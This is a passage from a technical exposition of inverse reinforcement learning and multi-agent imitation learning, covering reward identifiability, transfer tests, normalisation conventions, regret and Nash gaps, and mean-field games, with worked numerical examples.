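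This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of behaviour wherever the agent still can't influence the weather, but it would matter if the agent could move to a drier city. Rolland and colleagues therefore set a weaker condition for transfer, requiring only that every reward that fits the observed experts give the correct policy in one particular new environment. This is true exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow the set of rewards further. One can test this by adding the new environment's equations, which bring |S| new unknowns, to the matrix. The condition holds if the rank rises by exactly |S|.

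For example, suppose the reward for A is 1 higher in rain and 1 lower in dry weather, and the agent must choose tomorrow's state before it knows tomorrow's weather. If it rains half the time, independently from day to day, the adjustment averages zero and doesn't affect behaviour. If it rains 80% of the time, the reward for A is 0.6 higher on average and the agent favours it. Records from one rain frequency therefore aren't enough to predict behaviour at another. Records from two frequencies are enough to predict it at any frequency, as long as the switch doesn't change, because two averages determine the separate effects of wet and dry weather.

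Rolland and colleagues found the same pattern on a 400-state grid where wind pushes the agent. Each additional expert, up to the fourth, narrowed the reward further when it acted under a different wind distribution. With four experts, Rolland and colleagues could predict behaviour under other wind distributions, although the reward was still not identifiable. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many values the exogenous variable can take, which fits the rain example.

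Rolland and colleagues also tested a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799, but two experts who faced small productivity shocks were still enough to predict investment under much larger ones. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, it became exactly identifiable. Even the additive constant was determined, because no weighted sum of those three features is constant.

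When only the discount factor changes, behaviour under two discount factors is provably enough to predict behaviour under any third if at least one action can be taken before or after any other action without changing where the agent ends up. An action that leaves the agent in place always meets this condition. If no action meets it, the prediction can fail.

### Choosing the environments

An analyst who can design environments can narrow down the reward even if the expert never makes mistakes. Amin and Singh study a perfect optimiser whose reward depends only on the state. In their example, a mouse always takes the shortest path to a location x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at y, and its behaviour in the original maze fits both explanations. The experimenter can move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four. If the mouse now goes to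 y, then y must have some reward, and the distances limit how much smaller that reward can be than the one at x.

If the experimenter can set any transition probabilities, Amin and Singh's method finds the whole reward up to scale and a constant:

1. Pair up the states and let the expert either stay in its current state or move to the other one. Keep the preferred state from each pair and repeat until only the best state remains.
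2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p.
4. Adjust p by repeated halving until the expert is nearly indifferent. With the worst reward set to 0 and the best to 1, the state's reward is p.

Suppose four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the state with reward 2, the expert accepts the gamble at p = 1/2, refuses it at 1/4 and accepts it at 3/8. The search converges to 1/3, which is that state's reward on the 0-to-1 scale. A single environment can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(|S|/ε), where ε is the allowed error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, about 27 experiments are enough.

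The method fails if the expert's reward is constant or the experimenter cannot create the necessary gambles. In a maze, for example, no arrangement of walls lets a mouse move directly from one corner to the opposite one. When the available environments are limited in this way, Amin and Singh choose each new one to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, assuming the least informative response. Their procedure needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan to rule out nearly as many rewards. They tested it on 10-by-10 mazes with rewards between 0 and 10. The best single-maze method still had an average error of more than 5 in its worst cell.

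### Assumptions that replace a second environment

Without a second environment, we can instead make an assumption about the reward, for example that it depends only on the state. For the working switch, the log-odds of switching in A are then γ[v(B) − v(A)]/λ, so the policy determines the difference in values. The expert who chooses evenly must value A and B equally, so the reward is constant. This leaves only the first of the two rewards, since the second depends on the action.

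The data can sometimes refute this assumption. Under a state-only reward, the log-odds of switching in B must be the negative of those in A, so an expert who switches 60% of the time in both states cannot have such a reward. But the choices of the expert who chooses evenly are consistent with a state-only reward even if the second reward is the true one, so an analyst needs another reason to believe the assumption.

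If some state-only reward fits, it is unique up to a constant under the same condition that makes two discount factors sufficient. For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues restate this condition in terms of links between states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of these links must connect all states. A factory fails this condition if its day-shift states always lead to night-shift states and its night-shift states always lead to day-shift states. With γ = 0.8, adding 1 to every daytime reward and subtracting 1.25 from every night-time reward changes no decision, because the discounted night-time loss (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) cancels the daytime gain before it. The adversarial method described earlier, which recovers state-only rewards, needs a similar condition, but Cao and colleagues point out that the original statement of that condition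 doesn't make clear what actions must be available.

If transitions are random, linked states are enough when each state has as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states. Fewer actions can also be enough, because the exact requirement is still the condition on expected next values. An agent with only one action never meets that condition, since it behaves the same way whatever the reward.

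A deadline also provides information about the reward. Suppose the task with the working switch ends after a fixed number of steps, with nothing to gain afterwards. On the last step the future doesn't matter, so an agent with the second reward chooses as it would with a broken switch, pressing it 73% of the time in A and 27% in B. On all earlier steps it chooses evenly. Choices on the last step show the difference between the two actions in each state, and choices on the step before show how A compares with B. This works only if the analyst knows when the task ends and what the expert receives at the end, and if the reward doesn't change over time. If the reward can be different at every step, the values remain as arbitrary as before.

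Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine in which deterministic problems with a deadline the reward can be identified. When λ = 1 and two trajectories start in the same state, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals the difference between their total rewards. The policy therefore determines every trajectory's total reward up to a constant. Recovering the reward for each step requires trajectories that combine the steps in enough different ways.

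Kim and colleagues show that if every state–action pair can eventually lead to every other, a long enough deadline is enough to identify the reward exactly when the lengths of all loops have no common divisor greater than 1. Cao and colleagues give an example in which X leads to Y or Z, Z leads to Y, and Y leads to X. The loops take two and three steps, and a deadline of seven steps is enough to identify the reward. If Z led back to X instead, every loop would take an even number of steps, and the reward could not be identified, for the same reason as in the factory with two shifts.

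An action that leaves the agent in place creates a loop of length 1, which satisfies the condition. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist studying mice in a maze to let the mice stand still. This advice depends on the task having a deadline. The switch also has a "stay" action, but its reward remains ambiguous when the task goes on forever and the policy never changes.

The method can fail when transitions are random. If every action leads to a uniformly random state, an agent that receives 10 extra reward in one state behaves just like an agent with a constant reward, because neither can affect where it goes. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions by requiring enough action sequences with independent patterns of expected visits.

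### Conventions that add no evidence

Many methods return a single reward without this additional information by normalising the reward, which means adding a rule that selects one member of the feasible set. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) describes several such rules. The simplest uses the logarithm of the expert's policy as the reward. Another sets the reward for a reference action to zero in every state. The paper's general version fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy.

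The machine operator with λ = 1 and γ = 0.8 repairs a worn machine 56% of the time. All the rewards in this table explain that behaviour exactly, but their predictions differ if the environment changes so that only one repair in five succeeds.

| Rule | Run worn | Repair worn | Run sound | Repair sound | Predicted repair rate after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing pays 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 38% |
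| Running pays 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 84% |
| Logarithm of the policy | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.13 | −2.13 | 56% |

The first row is the true reward, but the data do not favour it over the others. A manager who knows that a repair has no immediate cost or benefit has a reason to choose it. The rule is therefore evidence when someone has established that fact, but only a convention when the analyst chose it for convenience. The last row always predicts that the expert's policy will stay the same, because every state has a value of zero under that reward.

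All three rewards still give the same differences in score between policies in the original environment, such as the 3-point difference between always and never repairing a worn machine. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore use the logarithm of the expert's policy to estimate these differences without finding the true reward. They also estimate what happens when some actions become unavailable and the expert adjusts. As long as the remaining actions keep their effects, all rewards in the feasible set lead to the same new policy.

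Van der Laan and colleagues' estimates are √n-consistent, meaning the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Four times as many trajectories therefore halve the width of a confidence interval. The result covers single quantities such as a policy's score. It requires the expert to take every action with at least a minimum probability, and the estimates of the policy and transitions to improve fast enough. The paper takes the discount factor as known and sets λ to 1, so the results are in units of λ.

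Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a whole reward function instead. They first fit the expert's policy to one long record by penalised maximum likelihood, then select a reward by least squares, weighting each state–action pair by how often the expert visits it in the long run. Their error bounds depend on how complex the class of candidate policies is and, for neural networks, on how smoothly the Q function varies with the state. Estimates of an unknown smooth function generally converge more slowly than the 1/√n rate for a single number.

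Belomestny and colleagues say that their rule chooses a representative from the compatible rewards and does not remove the ambiguity. Any such error bound or confidence interval therefore applies to the reward that the rule selects, which may not be the expert's. More data bring the estimate closer to that selected reward. If an analyst applied the second rule in the table to a million trajectories, the prediction would be very precise but still close to 84% instead of 38%.

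### Which data or assumption to seek

The right addition depends on what the reward is for. The following procedure assumes an entropy-regularised expert and a known discount factor.

1. **Comparing policies in the same environment, or removing some actions.** Seek nothing more. Use the logarithm of the policy and report differences between scores.
2. **Predicting behaviour in one particular new environment.** Write down its transition probabilities and run the rank test for transfer. If it passes, any reward that fits the observed experts will do. If it fails, compute the prediction under several rewards that fit, and look for a record on which they disagree.
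3. **Predicting behaviour in many new environments, or explaining what the expert values.** Seek a second environment in which the same actions have clearly different effects, or an expert with a different discount factor. Check both the rank and the singular values before collecting the data. If there are exogenous variables, settle for transfer or find a short list of features that is known to contain the reward.
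4. **No new record is available.** Look for a fact about the reward that someone can establish independently, such as the immediate cost of one action in every state. Test any implications that the data could refute, and report how much the prediction varies across the assumptions that remain plausible.

For a perfect optimiser, even the first use may need more data, because the policy doesn't determine the size of the losses. Chosen environments or gambles can provide that data.

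Suppose the manager of the machines wants to know what operators will do when only one repair in five succeeds. The transfer test fails, and the three rules predict repair rates of 38%, 56% and 84%. The manager might have a second plant where half the repairs succeed and the operators have the same reward and λ. The combined records from the two plants would determine the reward up to a constant. The three rules predict that operators at the second plant repair a worn machine 48%, 70% and 56% of the time, in the order of the table. About 600 recorded decisions would give a standard error of 2 percentage points, which is small enough to tell these predictions apart.

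## Checking the match when several agents can respond

In the examples so far, the environment has reacted to the learner by fixed rules. Other agents may instead change their behaviour when doing so benefits them, and a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly can then get very different results.

A Markov game is an MDP with several agents. At each step, every agent chooses an action. The list of these choices, called the joint action, determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent i has its own reward function and therefore its own score J_i. Unless γ appears, episodes below last T steps and rewards are not discounted.

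In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) study a mediator that learns to coordinate other agents, such as a navigation app that directs drivers. The mediator privately recommends an action to each agent at each step. It learns from demonstrations by an expert mediator, perhaps an earlier version of the app. The learner does not know what the drivers want, and the drivers are free to ignore its recommendations.

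Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who goes alone gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both go, each gets −10. The mediator tosses a coin and tells one driver to go and the other to wait. Neither gains by disobeying, because the driver told to wait knows that the other is going. A mediator's policy with this property is a correlated equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents also choose independently of each other, so they need no mediator. Always letting the same driver go is a Nash equilibrium, but the coin toss is not.

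### The value gap and the regret gap

A deviation is a rule that specifies what one agent does in each state after each recommendation. The regret of a mediator's policy is the most that any single agent can gain by adopting a deviation while all the others obey. This regret is zero in a correlated equilibrium.

Tang and colleagues compare a learner with the expert in two ways. The value gap is the largest imitation gap of any agent when every agent follows the learner's instructions. The regret gap, which Waugh and colleagues introduced for one-shot games, is the learner's regret minus the expert's. If the learner tells both drivers to wait, each scores 0 instead of the expert's average of 0.5, so the value gap is 0.5. Either driver could gain 1 by going, and the expert's regret is 0, so the regret gap is 1.

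If the expert's regret is at most δ₁ and the regret gap is at most δ₂, the learner's regret is at most δ₁ + δ₂. But an individual agent's incentive to disobey can change even when the regret gap is zero. Suppose that under the expert, driver 1 could gain 5 by disobeying and driver 2 could gain nothing, while under the learner, driver 2 could gain 5 and driver 1 nothing. The regret gap is zero, but driver 2 now has a strong reason to disobey. This cannot happen if the expert is in a correlated equilibrium.

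To see why the two gaps differ, take one agent and one deviation. The agent's gain from deviating under the learner is the sum of three terms:

The gain from deviating under the learner equals
[score after deviating under the learner − score after the same deviation under the expert]
+ [gain from deviating under the expert]
+ [expert's score − learner's score].

The last term is the ordinary imitation gap, which single-agent methods can make small. The middle term depends only on the expert. The first term depends on what each mediator recommends after the agent deviates, possibly in states that never occur in the demonstrations.

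### Equal occupancy, unequal regret

Tang and colleagues prove that the first term can be as large as the horizon allows, even when the learner matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly. In their example, two players share a reward that depends only on the state, and each can choose action a₁, a₂ or a₃.

| State | Expert recommends | Learner recommends | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | a₁ to both | a₁ to both | Obeying leads to s₂. If player 1 plays a₂ instead, the next state is s₁. |
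| s₁ | a₃ to both | a₁ to both | If player 1 plays a₂ and player 2 plays a₁, the next state is s₃. If player 2 plays a₃, player 1 cannot reach s₃. |
| s₂, s₄, … | Same as the learner | Same as the expert | The reward is 0 until the end. |
| s₃, s₅, … | Same as the learner | Same as the expert | The reward is 1 per step until the end. |

If both players obey, they pass through s₀, s₂, s₄ and so on under either mediator and never reach s₁, the only state where the mediators differ. The occupancy measures are therefore identical, so the scores are equal under every reward.

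Suppose player 1 plays a₂ whenever the mediator recommends a₁. Under the learner, the players move from s₀ to s₁ and then to s₃, and collect 1 on each of the remaining T − 2 steps. Under the expert, player 2 plays a₃ in s₁ and the deviation earns nothing. With T = 100, the three terms for the learner are 98, 0 and 0, and the regret gap is 98. More demonstrations would not help, because none of them would include s₁.

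Because the players share the reward, this deviation benefits both. If player 2 instead loses 1 whenever player 1 gains 1, a deviation can hurt the player who obeys. The expert's regret is still zero, since player 2 can't do better than 0, but under the learner, player 1 can now take 98 from player 2.

Unlike a single learner that strays into an unvisited state by mistake, player 1 has an incentive to go there.

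With only one agent, the regret gap equals the imitation gap. Deviating then means following another policy, so regret is the best possible score minus the agent's own score, and the best score cancels when we subtract one regret from the other. For the worn machine, never repairing has a regret of 8 − 5 = 3 and always repairing has a regret of 0, so the regret gap is 3, the same as the imitation gap.

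### When equal regret implies equal scores

Tang and colleagues also prove a converse. If agents may use any deviation, and the learner's regret is no greater than the expert's under every reward that depends on state and joint action, then the learner and the expert have equal scores under every such reward.

The proof uses rewards that are −1 for one joint action in one state and 0 otherwise. An agent can avoid the loss by never playing its part of that joint action, so its best deviation scores 0. Its regret is then the expected number of times the joint action occurs in that state. If the learner's regret is no greater than the expert's for every such reward, no entry of the learner's occupancy measure exceeds the expert's. The entries of each measure add up to T, so the two measures are equal.

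Equal regret under the true reward alone does not guarantee equal scores. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose a₁, 2 if both choose a₂, and nothing otherwise. The expert recommends a₂ and the learner recommends a₁. A player who alone departs from either recommendation gets nothing, so both regrets are zero, but the learner's players earn half as much as the expert's. A user therefore has to check the scores as well as the regret.

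### Learning what the expert would do after a deviation

To control the regret gap, the learner needs to know what the expert recommends in the states that a deviation can reach. Tang and colleagues analyse two ways to find out. Both analyses assume that one joint action can change any agent's expected total by at most a constant u if everyone except one deviating agent follows the expert's recommendations afterwards. This constant plays the same role as H in the CLIFF and LOOP problems, and in the worst case it is about as large as T.

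One way to bound the regret gap is to assume coverage, meaning that the expert spends at least a fraction β of its time in each state. If the learner's average error in the expert's states is ε, behavioural cloning of the joint policy has a regret gap of at most order εuT/β. IRL has the same bound if its reward class contains every reward. The single-agent bounds still hold for the value gap, and IRL's bound there is smaller than cloning's by a factor of T.

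Dividing by β matters because deviating agents can spend much more time in a state than the expert does. In the example with T = 100, suppose the expert's recommendations lead to s₁ in one episode out of 1,000. A learner that is always wrong in s₁ has an average error of only 0.00001, because s₁ takes up just one of the 100 steps in each of those episodes. Player 1 can still go to s₁ in every episode and gain 98.

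Tang and colleagues propose an algorithm for this case, MALICE, that gives more weight to such errors. It multiplies the error in each state by how often the state occurs when an agent deviates under the learner, divided by how often it occurs under the expert. It then trains against the deviation with the largest weighted error. In the example, the weight on s₁ is 1,000 and the weighted error is 0.01. The regret gap is at most of order εuT, where ε is now the weighted error, which gives 0.01 × 98 × 100 = 98. MALICE still needs coverage, because otherwise the ratio could be infinite.

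The other algorithm, BLADES, extends DAgger to agents who deviate, and it needs an expert it can query. It runs the learner with each possible deviation, asks the expert for recommendations in the states reached, and retrains on all the answers so far. The bound is again of order εuT, where ε is now the error in the states that deviations reach.

Both algorithms go through every deviation in turn, which is feasible only for a short list. An agent with three actions in each of ten states has 3³⁰ deviations, about 200 trillion, because it can respond differently to each recommendation in each state. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work. A user can test a few plausible deviations, but the guarantee covers only those. However many deviations are tested, the guarantee doesn't cover several agents deviating together.

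### Nash equilibria from recordings alone

Bergerault and colleagues study a learner that has only recordings of an expert in Nash equilibrium, in a setting where agents choose independently. They measure the learner's policies by the Nash gap, the most that any agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. If the expert visits every state and the learner matches its occupancy measure exactly, the Nash gap is 0. If the expert leaves some states unvisited, the Nash gap can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), as an adapted version of Tang and colleagues' example shows.

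In practice, occupancy measures never match exactly. Bergerault and colleagues prove that computing the smallest Nash gap possible for a given error in the occupancy measure is PPAD-hard, even for a one-shot game between two players with known payoffs. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no fast general method is known.

Checking one particular learned policy is much easier if the rewards and transition probabilities are known:

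1. Pick an agent and fix the learned policies of all the others. The agent now faces an ordinary MDP.
2. Compute the agent's best score in that MDP and subtract its score under its own learned policy.
3. Repeat this for every agent and take the largest difference, which is the Nash gap.

Bergerault and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the Nash gap for experts who play dominant strategies, which are best whatever the others do. With n agents, rewards between −1 and 1, and an average cloning error of at most ε per agent, the gap is at most 2nε/(1 − γ)². For two agents with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.4, while the largest possible gap is 20. The bound doesn't require coverage, because an agent's best reply is always the expert's own policy and it gains nothing by leading the others into unfamiliar states.

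In most games, an agent's best reply depends on what the others do. Bergerault and colleagues define δ(ε) as the most an agent's best reply can change, measured in the states the expert visits, when the others' policies change by ε. The bound then becomes [2nε + δ(ε)]/(1 − γ)². If δ(0.001) is 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2, the bound in the same example rises from 0.4 to 5.4. They argue that entropy regularisation helps because it makes best replies change more smoothly.

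### Why one equilibrium fits many games

A learner could instead infer the agents' rewards and use them to work out what to do in new states. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) shows why this is harder than with one agent.

Suppose an analyst sees both players choose a₁ in the earlier game, which pays 1 if both choose a₁ and 2 if both choose a₂. The analyst learns only that a₁ is at least as good as a₂ for a player whose partner chooses a₁, and learns nothing about either player's reward when the partner chooses a₂.

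The analyst might therefore infer a reward that gives both players 1 unless both choose a₂, when they get 0. Under this reward, player 1 choosing a₁ and player 2 choosing a₂ is also an equilibrium. In the true game, that pair of choices yields nothing, and player 1 could get 2 by switching. If the players choose once and receive the same payoff at every step, with γ = 0.9, the Nash gap is 20.

Freihaut and Ramponi prove that in some games this kind of failure can produce a Nash gap of order 1/(1 − γ), even if the method is given the exact observed equilibrium and avoids constant rewards. Observing all the equilibria would rule out many misleading rewards, but computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general.

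Freihaut and Ramponi therefore turn to entropy-regularised agents. In a quantal response equilibrium, each agent's policy is the entropy-regularised reply to the others' policies. Every action has some probability, so the agents also show how they respond to unusual choices. In their tests on simple games, rewards inferred from such agents produced no new pure equilibria and correlated more closely with the true rewards.

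Freihaut and Ramponi also state that regularisation makes the equilibrium unique, but this holds only if the regularisation is strong enough. Suppose two players each get 1 for making the same choice and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.25, there are three equilibria, in which both players choose a₁ with probability 98%, 50% or 2%. Only the 50% equilibrium remains when λ is at least 0.5.

### Which rewards the agents' choices determine

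Even a unique regularised equilibrium leaves much of the reward undetermined. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 chooses between x and y, and y always gives 0. Under one reward, x also gives 0. Under another, x gives 3 if the opponent plays b₁ and −7 if the opponent plays b₂. If the opponent plays b₁ 70% of the time, x gives 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0 on average, so the agent chooses x half the time under either reward. If the opponent instead plays b₁ 50% of the time, the average falls to −2 under the second reward, and the agent chooses x only 12% of the time.

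In general, the agent's choices depend on its average reward against the opponent's current policy. Fixing that policy gives a single-agent problem, so Cao and colleagues' results apply to the average reward. These results cannot determine the reward for each joint action, because with |A| actions for the agent and |B| for its opponent, the reward has |A||B| entries per state, but the agent's policy has only |A|.

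Changing the opponent's policy can provide the second environment, because it changes the transition probabilities the agent faces. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that the average reward is then identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix from the previous section has rank 2|S| − 1. Their theorem assumes that the average reward is the same against both opponents, which is not true of the reward with 3 and −7.

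The full reward is identifiable up to a constant if it is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the agent's own action and one that depends on the opponent's, and if further rank conditions hold. The sum form excludes any reward for coordination, because the benefit of an action would then depend on what the other player does.

Their sample bound assumes a simulator that an analyst can query for any state and joint action. Leaving out logarithms and the scale of the rewards, the number of samples needed to bring the error down to ε is of order

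γ²|S||A||B| / [(1 − γ)⁴ε²p⁴],

where p is the smallest probability that either agent gives to any action. If p is halved, the bound rises 16-fold. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with three actions each have 59,049.

### Choosing policies that reveal the reward

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) object in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* that regret and the Nash gap hold the other agents' policies fixed, although real opponents adapt. They study repeated one-shot games in which a leader commits to a policy and an entropy-regularised follower responds. For example, rangers set a patrol schedule and poachers decide where to go. The rangers need only an estimate of the poachers' reward that is good enough to choose a schedule that works almost as well as the best one against the poachers' actual responses.

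In some games, no method that relies only on the responses to one fixed policy can guarantee, with a probability above one half, that the leader's shortfall is below a certain positive constant, however many responses it uses. For example, a leader who always plays b₁ 70% of the time can't distinguish the reward with 3 and −7 from the reward that is always 0, even though the two rewards would lead the follower to respond very differently to other policies.

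Their algorithm therefore varies the leader's policy. It assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features and works as follows:

1. Collect responses to a planned set of policies.
2. Find the feature weights that make all the responses so far most likely.
3. Choose the policy whose response should reduce the remaining uncertainty most, observe one response, and return to step 2.

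After K rounds of step 3, the leader's shortfall is, with high probability, at most of order d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the game. In the worst case, no method can do better than order √(d/K). Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many rounds.

The guarantee also requires a long first step, whose length grows with e^(2S/λ), where S is the upper limit on the size of the feature weights. This factor is about 7 for S/λ = 1 and 22,000 for S/λ = 5. A follower who almost always takes the best action therefore takes longer to learn from, because it rarely takes any other action.

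In a simulated anti-poaching task with 50 random seeds, the algorithm roughly matched or outperformed five alternatives, three of which had the advantage of sampling from a known equilibrium. The method does not yet cover games in which actions change the state.

### When one agent joins a large population

In a mean-field game, each agent responds to how a very large population is distributed over the states. A single agent is too small to change that distribution, so it can't lead the others into unvisited states as player 1 did. A learner that copies the expert perfectly in the situations the population encounters therefore recovers the equilibrium.

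The difficulty arises when the learned policy copies the expert imperfectly. In *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, Lambrecht and Laurière (2026) study populations that face random shocks affecting everyone at once, such as a financial crisis. They separate two goals. Performance matching is about how well one learner does among experts. Equilibrium recovery is about how much one agent could gain by deviating if the whole population used the learned policy.

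If the learner's action probabilities differ from the expert's by at most ε on average at every step, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the performance gap over T steps is at most εT². This holds however sharply rewards or transitions react to the population. For equilibrium recovery, the bound with the same ε contains the factor (1 + L_P + L_E)^T, where L_P limits how strongly transitions react to the population's distribution and L_E limits how strongly policies react to it. If ε instead measures the difference between the population's distributions over states and actions, the bound grows only as T².

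The table gives the bounds for T = 20, ε = 0.001, L_P = L_E = 0.5 and a similar constant of 1 for the reward.

| Goal | What ε compares | Largest possible shortfall or gain |
|---|---|---|
| Performance matching | Action probabilities | 0.4 |
| Performance matching | Distributions | 0.43 |
| Equilibrium recovery | Distributions | 1.29 |
| Equilibrium recovery | Action probabilities | 5,243 |

No agent can gain more than 40 in this game, so the last bound gives no information. A small cloning error therefore doesn't rule out a large gain from deviating, though this doesn't show that cloning fails.

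In three simulated environments, Lambrecht and Laurière found that policies that ignored the population's distribution failed to reproduce the equilibrium. A learned policy meant for a whole population should therefore observe that distribution. The test is to simulate the population under many different shocks and compute how much one agent could gain by deviating, because a good score among experts doesn't measure that gain.
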